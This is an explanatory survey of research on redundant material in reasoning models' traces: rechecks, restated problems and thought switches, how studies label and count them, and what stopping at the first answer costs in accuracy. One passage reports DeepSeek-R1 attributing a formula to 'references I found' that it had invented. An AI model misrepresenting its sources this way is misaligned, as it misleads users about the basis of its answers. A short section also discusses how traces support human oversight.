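# Redundant content in long reasoning traces: what fills them and which parts affect the answer

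## What a long reasoning trace contains and what "redundant" can mean

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. Given a mathematics problem, it first produces a reasoning trace, in which it may set up the problem, try a method, check the result, drop the method and start on another. It then gives a short final answer. Earlier language models could also work step by step when asked, but they usually followed one approach to its end. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer models as exploring and verifying several solutions before settling on one.

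Much of this text looks superfluous to a human reader. For example, the model derives an answer it has already reached, or copies out the question. Experiments can test whether such passages affect the final answer, but researchers have reached very different figures, partly because they define "redundant" differently.

### How training produced long traces

OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models widely known in 2024, but OpenAI kept the model's traces and training recipe private. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, whose parameters anyone can download, and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from an ordinary language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

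For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. The program compared each final answer with the known correct one, or ran the model's code against test cases, and gave a further reward for placing the reasoning between the right tags. Training then pushed the model towards or away from attempt *i* according to its advantage, which is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16)

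The reward doesn't depend on the content or length of the reasoning, so a correct answer after 300 tokens gets the same reward as one after 3,000. During training, the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote longer and longer responses, with more checking and more alternative approaches. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At one point its use of the word "wait" jumped, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

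Some of this habit predates reinforcement learning, though. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 mathematics questions and found "wait" and similar self-corrections already in its responses. They were more frequent in R1-Zero, but were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, the version most people use, was also trained on example traces that DeepSeek had filtered and partly corrected by hand, so Marjanović and colleagues caution that this selection may partly explain why its traces sound human. Many smaller models write in the same way because their developers trained them to imitate R1's output ("distillation").

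### Tokens, steps and readable traces

Researchers measure the length of a trace in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model writes one at a time. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per answer.

Researchers have no agreed way to divide a trace into steps, so the percentage of steps reported as redundant depends in part on the method used. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) starts a new step at every line break, while *Thought Anchors* (2025) works with single sentences. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) splits at blank lines and before any sentence that opens with a word such as "So", "Wait" or "Alternatively", then merges every piece shorter than 12 words into the one before it. Marjanović and colleagues inspected R1's traces by hand and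 found that line breaks do not reliably match units of thought. They instead used four larger stages: a definition of the problem, a long first pass that ends in an interim answer, a varying number of reconsiderations, and a final decision.

Most of these studies use open-weight models, whose parameters are downloadable. Researchers can read their full traces, stop one halfway, delete a sentence, or let the model continue from an edited version. Closed models give researchers much less access. OpenAI offers a summary instead of the raw reasoning tokens. Anthropic's *Thinking* guide for the Claude models states that no setting returns the raw trace and that a separate model writes the summaries.

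The evidence comes mainly from DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3, OpenAI's open gpt-oss models and various distilled models, and mostly from mathematics. It is uncertain how far it applies to closed models. Anthropic describes Claude as restating what a user asks, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that fail, which sounds similar to what the open models do. Even among open models, Marjanović and colleagues found that Qwen3 reasons much like R1, while gpt-oss follows a very different pattern.

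### Four kinds of material

Marjanović and colleagues print and annotate an R1 trace about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber. R1 copies out the question, paraphrases it, works out 2 + 1 and gets 3 bolts. It then writes "Wait" and repeats the sum. It checks whether "half that much" could have another meaning, rereads the question and gets 3 again. It writes "Alternatively", tries reading the phrase as half of the total, rejects that reading and gets 3 once more. This short trace contains the four kinds of material that most of the research is about.

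A *recheck* is text after the first candidate answer that verifies or re-derives it. A candidate answer is any answer to the question that the model states in the trace. Kang and colleagues classify rechecks by whether and how the answer changes. A confirmatory recheck leaves the answer unchanged, even if it was wrong, and a corrective recheck changes a wrong answer to a right one. The model can also replace one wrong answer with another, or abandon a right answer for a wrong one. All the rechecks in the robe trace are confirmatory.

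*Reflection markers* are words such as "wait" and "hmm" that often open a check or a change of mind. They are easy to count, but the count can easily be too high. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for shortening traces, has a list of reflection and switching words that includes "but", "now", "again" and "any", which appear in all kinds of sentences. A marker can also appear without a check. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), which sorts sentences from traces into categories, the leading example of a re-evaluation signal is only "Wait, but wait."

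*Restated problem text* repeats or paraphrases the question or its conditions. It usually comes at the start of a trace but can return later, as when R1 rereads the line about the robe.

A *thought switch* is a move from one approach to another, often introduced by "alternatively", though that word too is an imperfect guide because it may only be a habit of style. Switching can be useful, as *SmartSwitch* (2025) points out, because a model that could never leave a failing approach would do worse. It becomes a problem when the model leaves a promising approach before working it through, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) named *underthinking* in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. *Overthinking* is the opposite problem, in which the model generates many tokens after the answer is already available.

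These kinds overlap. A recheck often opens with a marker and may quote the question again. If it uses a new method, it is also a thought switch.

### An example in eight steps

Real traces are too long to analyze in full here, so the following example is constructed. It answers the question "What remainder does 7^10 leave on division by 5?"

1. Okay, so I need to find the remainder that 7^10 leaves on division by 5.
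2. Let me multiply it out: 7^2 = 49, 7^3 = 343, 7^4 = 2401, and so on.
3. Alternatively, 7 leaves 2 on division by 5, so I can work with 2^10 instead.
4. 2^4 = 16, which leaves 1.
5. 2^10 = 2^4 × 2^4 × 2^2, so it leaves 1 × 1 × 4 = 4.
6. Wait, let me check: 2^10 = 1024, and 1024 leaves 4.
7. Also, the powers of 2 leave 2, 4, 3, 1 and then repeat, so the tenth leaves the same as the second, which is 4.
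8. The remainder is 4.

Step 1 is restated problem text. Step 2 begins an approach that would have worked, slowly, and step 3 is a thought switch to a quicker one. The first candidate answer comes at step 5, and it is correct. Steps 6 and 7 are confirmatory rechecks, one with a reflection marker and one without, and step 8 states the result. (Under the 12-word rule of Zhai and colleagues, steps 4, 6 and 8 would vanish into the steps before them.)

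### Three meanings of "redundant"

A step can be called redundant if it was **written after the answer was available**. In the eight-step example, the answer was available at step 5, so steps 6, 7 and 8 are redundant. If the answer becomes available at step k of N, the redundant share is 1 − k/N, which here is 1 − 5/8 = 37.5%.

Papers differ on when an answer becomes "available". Kang and colleagues count from the first candidate answer, right or wrong. Zhen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Overthinking*, count from the first correct answer, so they count nothing in a trace that never reaches one. *APR* (2026) found surplus text in traces with wrong final answers too, and argues for counting from the point where the answer stops changing. In the example, all three definitions give step 5. If step 5 had arrived at 3 and step 6 had corrected it to 4, the first candidate would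 still be at step 5, but the first correct answer and the point where the answer stops changing would both be at step 6.

Zhai and colleagues stop the trace after each step, make the model answer at once, and take the earliest step at which it answers correctly, even if the answer has not yet appeared in the text. On a problem this easy, a model might well succeed after step 3, or even after step 1, which would make 62.5% or 87.5% of the same eight steps redundant. They add that this measures whether the model still needs a step to reach the answer, not whether writing the step was useless.

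A step is **removable on its own** if deleting it and keeping all the others leaves the answer unchanged. Only an experiment can show how a particular model would respond, but the arithmetic gives a first idea. Step 1 can go because the question is still in the prompt, and step 2 can go because no later step uses it. Step 5 produced the answer, but it can go too because steps 6 and 7 each arrive at 4 without it. Only step 3 is doubtful, because it explains why every later calculation replaces 7 with 2.

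Under this test, steps 5, 6 and 7 are each removable, but removing all three leaves no calculation of the answer. A recheck makes the step it checks removable, so a trace can be full of steps that pass the test individually but can't all be removed together.

**Repeating earlier content.** Researchers measure repetition at several levels. Marjanović and colleagues count recurring five-word sequences, which catches only near-verbatim copying. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) divides a trace into equal segments, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and records how similar each segment is to its closest match earlier in the trace. Researchers can also group whole solutions by strategy, so that a second proof by the same method counts as a repeat even if the wording differs. In the example, step 1 repeats the question and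 step 8 repeats the result of step 5. Steps 6 and 7 are harder to classify because they reach an earlier result by new calculations.

| Step | After the answer was available (stated at step 5) | Removable on its own | Repeats earlier content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the question | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Starts multiplying out | No | Yes | No |
| 3. Reduces 7 to 2 | No | Doubtful | No |
| 4. Finds that 2^4 leaves 1 | No | Yes | No |
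| 5. First candidate answer | No | Yes | No |
| 6. Checks with 1024 | Yes | Yes | Result only |
| 7. Checks by the cycle | Yes | Yes | Result only |
| 8. States the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Step 2 probably contributes least, but it is redundant under only one of the three meanings. The meanings can also give very different results on real traces. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a 901-token reply to "what is 2 plus 3?" in which 4.3% of the tokens were useful when judged by the first correct answer and 35.8% when judged by the number of distinct strategies.

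Repeated content isn't necessarily useless either. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) took traces that had failed on grade-school word problems and put a restatement of the question back into them. Accuracy rose by 7.9 to 10.4 percentage points in two reasoning models, but did not rise in a model without reasoning training. Step 1 of the example could therefore help some models, even though it may look like the most obvious waste.

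### Cost and oversight

Every token in a trace takes time and computation. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge for reasoning tokens as output, including those the customer never sees, and OpenAI advises developers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together. Stopping a trace once it reaches an answer would save money, but it would lower accuracy if the later text sometimes corrects mistakes.

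The other concern is oversight. People read traces to find out how a model reached its answer, including whether it took an improper shortcut. Zhen and colleagues argue that padding makes it harder to identify the steps that support the answer. A reader may also credit the wrong step, which is why *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares the apparent importance of steps with their actual importance. In the example, the cycle of remainders in step 7 is the neatest argument in the trace, and a reader could easily take it for the model's reason, though the answer had already appeared in step 5.

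## Labelling the steps: what traces are made of, including restated problem text

The most direct way to find out what fills a reasoning trace is to split it into steps, label each step by what it appears to do, and count the labels. Researchers have done this for hundreds of thousands of steps. Their counts depend on how they split the traces, and what a step appears to do may differ from its effect on the answer.

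### Where one step ends

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the "Psyche" of Large Reasoning Models*, labelled 277,534 steps from DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics problems, starting a new step wherever the model left a blank line. This rule worked fairly well here, although Marjanović and colleagues had found R1's line breaks unreliable. Of the resulting paragraphs, 82.2% got a single label, about 16% got two, and 2% got more.

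Chen and colleagues then split 100 of the traces into sentences. This raised the average number of steps per trace from 111.7 to 182.3, and the share of steps with a single label from 73.2% to 89.0%. Deductive reasoning's share of steps rose by 6.15 percentage points, because a long derivation that had counted as one step now counted as several. The share for recalling and reorganizing earlier information fell by 3.34 points, nearly as much as the difference between right and wrong traces that the study treats as its first main finding.

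Traces can also be split at words that tend to open a new thought. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, measures the model's confidence at each "Wait" in a trace, or at 32 roughly evenly spaced ones if there are more. This is convenient for choosing where to interrupt a model but less suitable for an inventory, because everything between one "Wait" and the next becomes a single unit, even if it contains a whole solution.

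A language model can also divide a trace into steps. Marjanović and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o their rules and some hand-annotated examples, had it mark the four stages of their scheme in 400 of R1's traces, and then inspected the annotated traces. A language model can group several paragraphs that belong together, but its divisions are harder to reproduce than those made by splitting at blank lines.

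The measured share of each kind of step also depends on whether one counts paragraphs, sentences or tokens. Suppose a trace consists of a one-sentence paragraph restating the question and a second paragraph with nine sentences of algebra. The restatement is half of the paragraphs but a tenth of the sentences, and it could be an even smaller share of the tokens if the algebra sentences are long.

### Seventeen kinds of step

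Chen and colleagues drew on logic, education research and cognitive psychology for their categories. They report exact shares only for the five groups, and show the seventeen individual categories in a chart.

| Group | Categories | Share of steps, right answers | Share of steps, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Problem definition (paraphrasing the question or its goal); problem structuring (dividing it into parts); information organization (going back over earlier results or conditions) | 24.8% | 21.2% |
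| Inference | Deductive reasoning (applying a rule); inductive reasoning (generalizing from cases); abductive reasoning (proposing the likeliest explanation) | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Judgment | Principle selection (choosing a theorem or rule); evaluation of alternatives; conclusion decision (settling on an answer) | 13.7% | 8.0% |
| Suggestion | Strategic planning; branch changing (moving to another approach); hypothesis generation (guessing); analogy recall (citing a similar problem) | 14.7% | 15.1% |
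| Reflection | Self-monitoring evaluation (looking for errors); counterfactual thinking ("what if"); causal attribution (explaining why an attempt failed or worked); strategy regulation (adjusting the overall approach) | 23.3% | 22.1% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a step can have several labels. Some categories roughly match kinds of material researchers call redundant. Branch changing is a thought switch, and most rechecks would count as self-monitoring evaluation, though that label also covers checks the model makes before it has a candidate answer. Restated problem text has no category of its own. It counts as problem definition when the model paraphrases the problem at the start of a trace, and as information organization when the model repeats a condition later.

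Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 267,693 of the steps, and the researchers labelled the other 9,841, in 30 traces on problems from two 2025 mathematics competitions. They brought Gemini's labels closer to their own with a procedure called CAPO, which improves the written instructions and leaves the model unchanged. A language model compares its labels for a trace with the human ones and writes tips for doing better. CAPO adds the tips to the instructions, merges pairs of versions that work well, scores every version against the human labels, drops the worst and repeats the process. The definitions of the categories may change only slightly, so that the procedure can't improve its score by redefining them.

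Kappa, the usual measure of agreement between labellers, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa between the model and the experts was 0.811 over all decisions pooled, but 0.594 as an average that gives each category equal weight. The model is therefore much less reliable on some categories, probably the rare ones, than it is overall. It gave a step exactly the same labels as the experts about 60% of the time. The experts were the paper's own authors, and they corrected labels that CAPO had already filled in, which probably makes the agreement look better than if they had labelled the steps without them.

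### Categories that go with right and wrong answers

For each trace, Chen and colleagues calculated the proportion of steps in each of the seventeen categories. They then tested whether these proportions differed between right and wrong traces.

Information organization took up more of the successful traces than of the failed ones. The paper's text gives a difference of more than 4 percentage points, but one of its tables gives 1.1. The human-labelled traces, 15 right and 15 wrong, are too few to settle the matter, and their confidence intervals include zero. In one of the failures printed in the paper, R1 states that two conditions must hold, discusses the first, and then omits the second. Restating both conditions might have prevented this.

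Hypotheses and recalled analogies were more common in failed traces and came later. On average, a hypothesis appeared 35% of the way through a right trace and 47% of the way through a wrong one, while an analogy appeared at 40% and 48%. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a model that has run out of ideas and begins to speculate. In one trace about a Sudoku-like grid, R1 attributes a formula to "references I found", though it had invented those references, and settles on a wrong answer eight steps later. The Suggestion group as a whole shows almost no difference between right and wrong traces, so a scheme with only five categories would have missed the pattern.

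Reflection was about equally common in both. Most of it was self-monitoring, which seldom led R1 to explain what had gone wrong, and few of the checks after the first answer changed the result. In one exception printed in the paper, R1 is working on a geometry problem and finds that its coordinates give a triangle an area of 81, although part of that triangle is supposed to have an area of 288. It concludes that the coordinates came from code for drawing the figure and were not to scale, and starts over.

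Length complicates these comparisons, because Marjanović and colleagues found that R1's wrong traces are on average much longer than its right ones. A category that occurs about once per trace, such as the final decision, therefore takes up a smaller share of a wrong trace even if the model writes just as much of it. That could explain part of the gap in Judgment. Length is less likely to explain the gap in information organization. Chen and colleagues found that this category's share rises with trace length and problem difficulty, so it should be larger in wrong traces, but it is smaller.

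Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on two other sets of traces. MiniMax-M2, a newer reasoning model, wrote 431 steps per trace on the mathematics problems, against R1's 139. Information organization was again associated with right answers, but the late guessing did not appear, and self-monitoring was also associated with right answers, unlike in R1. The other set was 966 traces, with more than 420,000 steps, on programming problems from the competition site CodeForces. Information organization was 3 points more common in the successful traces, hypotheses and analogies again came later in the failures, and reflection was no more common in the successes. Of these results, only the one for information organization held in all three sets. Chen and colleagues also labelled 1,030 traces on commonsense questions, but R1 answered nearly all of them correctly, which left too few failures for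 a comparison.

### An estimate of unnecessary steps

In the same study, Chen and colleagues tried to measure how many steps the answer needs. For ten questions, they replaced a step with a corrupted version, had the model regenerate the rest of the trace, and repeated this many times. They scored each step by its *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS), which is high if corrupting the step often turns a right answer into a wrong one.

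The average PNS was 0.41 and the lowest was 0.21. After the researchers pruned the traces to keep the essential steps, the average rose to 0.88 and the lowest to 0.67. They take this as evidence of substantial redundancy, but note that the sample is small.

The rise doesn't show how large the redundant share is, because removing the lowest-scoring steps from almost any text would raise the average score. A low score may also mean that the step was superfluous, or that the model detected the corruption and redid the work, in which case the content was needed.

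### A second corpus of labelled sentences

In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025), Li, Fan and colleagues labelled 410,991 sentences written by 15 models in response to 100 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark. Their categories come from the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld, who recorded students and mathematicians thinking aloud and divided their work into "episodes" such as reading, planning and verifying. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) had earlier used these episodes to label both paragraphs and sentences from one reasoning model. Li and colleagues kept only the sentence labels and added an episode for stating the answer.

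They also labelled responses to 50 grade-school word problems from the benchmark GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of tokens in each episode for DeepSeek-R1 on both sets, and for Qwen3-32B on the olympiad problems with its reasoning mode on and off.

| Episode | R1, olympiad | R1, grade school | Qwen3, reasoning on | Qwen3, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read (goes over the problem) | 3.5 | 21.8 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
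| Analyze (works out concepts and structure) | 30.8 | 13.0 | 25.6 | 13.0 |
| Plan (commits to a strategy) | 5.7 | 4.1 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Implement (carries it out) | 36.4 | 29.7 | 36.9 | 65.8 |
| Explore (tries tentative ideas) | 9.2 | 6.9 | 11.6 | 1.0 |
| Verify (checks correctness) | 10.2 | 8.2 | 10.5 | 3.4 |
| Monitor (remarks on progress or confusion) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Answer (states the answer) | 2.9 | 14.9 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

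OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled the sentences. On more than 7,000 sentences that people had also labelled, it agreed with them 86.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83. Its most frequent error was to label analysis as implementation. People assigned 1,407 sentences to Analyze and 2,666 to Implement, while GPT-5 assigned 1,115 and 2,976. These errors nearly cancel when the two categories are combined, so the combined figure of 67% for R1 on olympiad problems is more trustworthy than the figure for either category alone.

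That 67% is close to the 63% to 65% that Chen and colleagues give for Inference. The two studies differ much more on checking. Verify and Monitor together make up 11.7% of R1's tokens, whereas Reflection makes up 22% to 23% of its steps. The studies used different problems, and Chen and colleagues allowed several labels per step. They also counted steps instead of tokens, which gives more weight to short checks. The 11.7% probably misses some rechecking, too, because when a model verifies a result by calculating it again, many of the sentences look like ordinary calculation. GPT-5's second most common error was labelling Verify sentences as Implement.

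In the two Qwen3 columns, turning on reasoning mode increases the average response from 2,649 tokens to 12,931. Verification grows from 91 tokens to 1,363 and exploration from 26 to 1,495, but analysis and calculation account for more than half of the additional text.

Composition also varies between models. On the grade-school problems, verification made up 55.9% of the tokens from Qwen3 in reasoning mode and 8.2% of those from R1. A figure for the share of verification in reasoning traces therefore means little unless the model and the difficulty of the questions are given.

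Sentence labels don't show whether a later stretch of calculation is new, so the larger units used by Marjanović and colleagues are better for this. In R1's traces, the longer reconsiderations after the first pass usually try a new way of breaking up the problem, while the shorter ones revisit earlier reasoning or drop an idea. One example asks how many ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them want to sit together. R1 finds the correct answer, 720, on its first pass. It then fixes one person's seat and gets 240, returns to 240 in its 13th cycle, abandons a formula in the 18th, and gets 480 in the 20th. A sentence-level scheme would label much of this Implement. Word-for-word repetition in R1's traces increased with the difficulty of the mathematics problems.

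### How much of a trace restates the problem

The number of sentences labelled Read is the closest measure of restated problem text in either corpus. Read is also one of the easier labels to apply. GPT-5 gave it to 259 of the 289 sentences that people marked as Read.

Li and colleagues tested seven open reasoning models on olympiad problems and found that Read took up 2.9% to 4.2% of the tokens, or about 300 to 415 tokens per response. On grade-school problems, the share rose to 21.8% for R1 and 6.5% for Qwen3. Qwen3's share was lower because long checks took up much of its responses.

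The jump for R1 may reflect shorter traces on easy problems rather than longer restatements. Marjanović and colleagues measured an average of 1,388 tokens for R1's traces on GSM8K. If the traces that Li and colleagues labelled were similar, 21.8% would be about 300 tokens, close to the 321 that R1 used for restatement on olympiad problems. This estimate is rough because the samples were different, but it fits another finding by Marjanović and colleagues, that R1 uses about the same amount of text to define the problem in mathematics, questions about a supplied document, grammatically confusing sentences and harmful requests. Restating the problem seems to take a roughly fixed amount of text, whatever the length of the trace.

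Most restatement comes at the start. Li and colleagues divided each response into 25 equal parts and found that Read steps fall off sharply after the beginning, while planning and analysis decline more gradually. Some restatements come later, usually to check a condition or resolve uncertainty about what the question means.

### Filler or reminder

Restated text is often very easy for the model to predict, which is one reason to regard it as filler. In *SLAT*, Yao, Luo and colleagues (2026) shaded each token of some traces by the probability the model had given it. In one trace, the model is asked which number is a multiple of every integer, and it repeats the phrase "multiple of every integer" in sentence after sentence, forming long blocks of near-certain tokens. In another, the model has to divide three men and four women into groups, and a similar block appears where it copies out the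 conditions. A third block is imitation Python code that checks a finished unit conversion and is unrelated to the question's wording. Yao and colleagues offer these as illustrations and did not count how often restatements are predictable.

They then trained models to avoid such blocks. Their program slides a seven-token window along the trace and counts each position where the model gave the whole window a probability of at least 0.9, which requires an average of about 98.5% per token. Each counted window slightly reduces the reward for a correct answer. In a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the average response across five mathematics benchmarks fell from 8,404 tokens to 4,176, while accuracy went from 66.0% to 66.4%. So the model could do without much of the predictable text. But the penalty applied to every predictable stretch, including routine algebra and stock phrases,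 so the result doesn't show what removing restatements alone would do.

Predictable text can still be useful. One of Chen and colleagues' examples of information organization is a pair of steps from one trace. In step 125, R1 calculates that a term equals −216/7, and in step 559 it writes the value again. The repetition is predictable from step 125, so it adds no new information. But a model that is about to use the number may work more reliably with a recent copy than with one from more than 400 steps back.

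The main argument for treating restatements as reminders is that they may counteract the "lost in the middle" problem, in which language models tend to use information in the middle of a long text less well than information at its beginning or end. Chen and colleagues suggest that repeating conditions and intermediate results has this effect, and they recommend rewarding such repetition during training.

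The evidence is a correlation between information organization and correct answers, which does not show that the recalled information caused the success. A model that understands a problem well may both organize its work and solve it, even if the organizing doesn't help. The category also includes both restated conditions and restated results, and the correlation may come entirely from the restated results.

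Li and colleagues found a more complicated pattern for Read. They fitted a statistical model to 500 traces from five open reasoning models to predict whether the answer is right from the length of the trace, the share of each episode and the frequency of each move from one episode to another. A positive coefficient means that a feature is associated with right answers. Moving from Read to Verify had a coefficient of +0.27, and from Read to Monitor +0.18. Moves back to reading the question had negative coefficients: −0.32 from Implement, −0.25 from Verify and −0.22 from Monitor.

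Li and colleagues interpret a return to the question in mid-calculation as a sign that the calculation has broken down. If so, the breakdown causes the rereading, and the rereading could even help. Similarly, people who take more medicine are sicker on average, but the medicine didn't make them ill. We therefore can't tell whether restated text helps from the positive correlation for information organization or the negative ones for rereading.

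An experiment that changes the text is better evidence. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao and colleagues put the question back into failed traces and performance improved, which supports the reminder view, at least for grade-school word problems. Because all of those traces had failed, the result may not extend to the ordinary case, in which a model restates a question at the start and then solves it.

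Models trained to write less provide some indirect evidence. Li and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 with three versions that other researchers had trained to be brief. L1, the briefest version, had an average response 75% shorter than the original's. Verification fell by 85%, from 1,131 tokens to 170, but Read fell by only 45%, from 414 to 227. The other two versions, which shortened responses by 59% and 46%, reduced Read by 36% and 34%. Training for brevity therefore cut restated problem text less than most of the trace. That might be because restating the problem helps the model reach the right answer, or because a habit at the start of a response is hard to train away.

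## Comparing the first answer with the last: what rechecks change

Labeling a step as a recheck doesn't show whether it changed the answer, so researchers mark every candidate answer in a finished trace and compare each one with the next and with the correct answer. If the model's first candidate and final answer are both correct, the text between them did not improve the answer.

### Solution rounds and two measures of efficiency

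In their 2024 study of overthinking, Chen, Xu and colleagues divided responses into *solution rounds*, each containing an explicit answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, on elementary-school word problems from the ASDIV collection, on GSM8K, and on MATH500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems. Across the three test sets, QwQ averaged 3.1 to 3.5 rounds per response and R1 4.3 to 4.5. Both wrote more rounds on easier problems. Within MATH500, R1 averaged 4.6 rounds on the two easiest levels and 3.9 on the two hardest, although its responses to the hard problems were longer.

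In more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer, that answer appeared in the first round, which generally took up less than 60% of the tokens.

The 92% figure counts only responses that eventually reach the right answer, so it can be high even when later rounds correct many of the initial errors. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 93 of 100 responses, and in 92% of those 93 it does so in the first round. It is then right at first in about 86 responses and wrong at first in the other 14, and later rounds correct 7 of those 14.

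Chen, Xu and colleagues also defined a measure called *outcome efficiency*. For N responses it is

ξ_O = (1/N) × Σ σ_i × (T̂_i / T_i)

Here T_i is the number of tokens in response i, T̂_i is the number up to the first correct answer, and σ_i is 1 if the response contains a correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. Their second measure, *process efficiency*, gives credit for variety:

ξ_P = (1/N) × Σ (D_i / T_i)

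D_i is the number of tokens in rounds that introduce a new strategy, whether or not the answer is right. GPT-4o grouped the rounds by strategy.

QwQ's 901-token reply to "what is 2 plus 3?" has 13 rounds, and all of them give 5. The first takes 39 tokens, so the outcome efficiency is 39/901 = 4.3%. GPT-4o found seven strategies: stating the fact, splitting the addition into smaller steps, counting objects, subtracting as a check, using algebra, converting the numbers to binary or Roman numerals, and asking whether a setting such as modular arithmetic would change the result. Rounds 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 12 introduced them, so the process efficiency is

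(39 + 109 + 39 + 29 + 29 + 19 + 59) / 901 = 323/901 = 35.8%

Most replies were less extreme. Across the three test sets, the two models' outcome efficiency ranged from 42% to 52% and their process efficiency from 62% to 71%. In the second round, the models often double-checked the first round with the same strategy, and in the third they were more likely to try a new one.

Outcome efficiency measures accuracy as well as waste, because a response without a correct answer scores zero. Llama 3.3, which is not a reasoning model and stops after one solution, had an outcome efficiency of 75.4% on MATH500, against 51.0% for R1, even though R1 solved 96.4% of the problems and Llama only 75.4%. Calculating the score also requires the correct answer, which the model doesn't have when it decides whether to check its work.

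### How often the answer changes

Kang and colleagues compared each candidate answer with the next in traces from eight open models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The mathematics problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the easier AMC competition, OlympiadBench and MATH500. Each model wrote 3,427 traces, of which 1,920 were repeated attempts at the 60 AIME problems.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b extracted the candidate answers. It read the question and the numbered lines of the trace, then listed each line that stated an answer or left only a trivial step, such as adding two numbers already found. A separate program checked whether each answer was right. There are five types of transition from one candidate to the next. Two are confirmatory (right to right, and wrong to the same wrong answer), one is corrective (wrong to right), and the other two are wrong to a different wrong answer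 and right to wrong.

More than 90% of the transitions were confirmatory, and in most cases fewer than 2% were corrective. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, though the averages in the paper's table give a range of about 15% to 41%. The final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first candidates. In separate experiments, Kang and colleagues found that rechecks can still be useful as training material.

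Four people audited the extraction on 100 traces and judged about 94% of the 426 candidates correct. They saw only the lines that gpt-oss-120b had picked, so the audit doesn't show how many answers the model missed. Kang and colleagues repeated the extraction with a second model and a second set of instructions, and the first candidate appeared at similar positions.

The confirmatory share probably includes some text that checks nothing, because gpt-oss-120b was instructed to record every restatement of an answer. If a model writes "so the answer is 12" and then "therefore, 12" on the next line, the pair counts as a confirmatory recheck.

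The 2% can also understate how often models correct wrong answers, because it is a share of all transitions, including those that start from a right answer and so can't be corrective. In *REIN* (2026), a system that reflects on a draft and can decline to answer corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and made 22 of 2,454 right drafts wrong (0.9%). The 82 corrections are only 2.6% of all 3,201 drafts.

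Kang and colleagues found more rechecks on easier problems, as did Chen, Xu and colleagues. Qwen3-8B stated an average of 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH500 and 3.7 on the harder 2025 AIME. But two of the eight models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and gpt-oss-20b, stated fewer candidate answers on MATH500 than on any other benchmark.

After its first candidate answer, Qwen3-8B wrote less on MATH500 (2,345 tokens) than on the 2025 AIME (3,705 tokens). Rechecking still took up a larger share of the MATH500 traces, 48% compared with 23%, mainly because the model reached its first answer after 2,522 tokens on MATH500 and 12,254 on the AIME.

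### Stopping at the first answer

If rechecks seldom change the answer, stopping at the first candidate should save tokens with little loss of accuracy. Kang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B. They trained a much smaller model to detect sentences that contain a candidate answer, and ended each trace when it found one. In a second version, another small model predicted from the question whether a trace would include a corrective recheck. If it predicted one, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third candidate.

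Always stopping at the first candidate saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, from 84.7% to 80.9%. The second version saved 24.5% and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. By changing the settings, Kang and colleagues could save 12.0% with a 1-point loss in accuracy, or 40.7% with an 8.1-point loss.

A loss of 3.8 points means that the share of wrong answers rose from 15.3% to 19.1%, an increase of about a quarter. On MATH500, where stopping saved half of the tokens, the error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%.

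The table compares the trial with the before-and-after figures for the same model.

| Test set | First candidate right | Final answer right | Right when stopped at first candidate | Tokens saved by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 77.9% | 28.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 65.0% | 23.2% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 90.0% | 36.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 76.9% | 28.4% |
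| MATH500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.4% | 49.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 84.7% | 80.9% | 29.9% |

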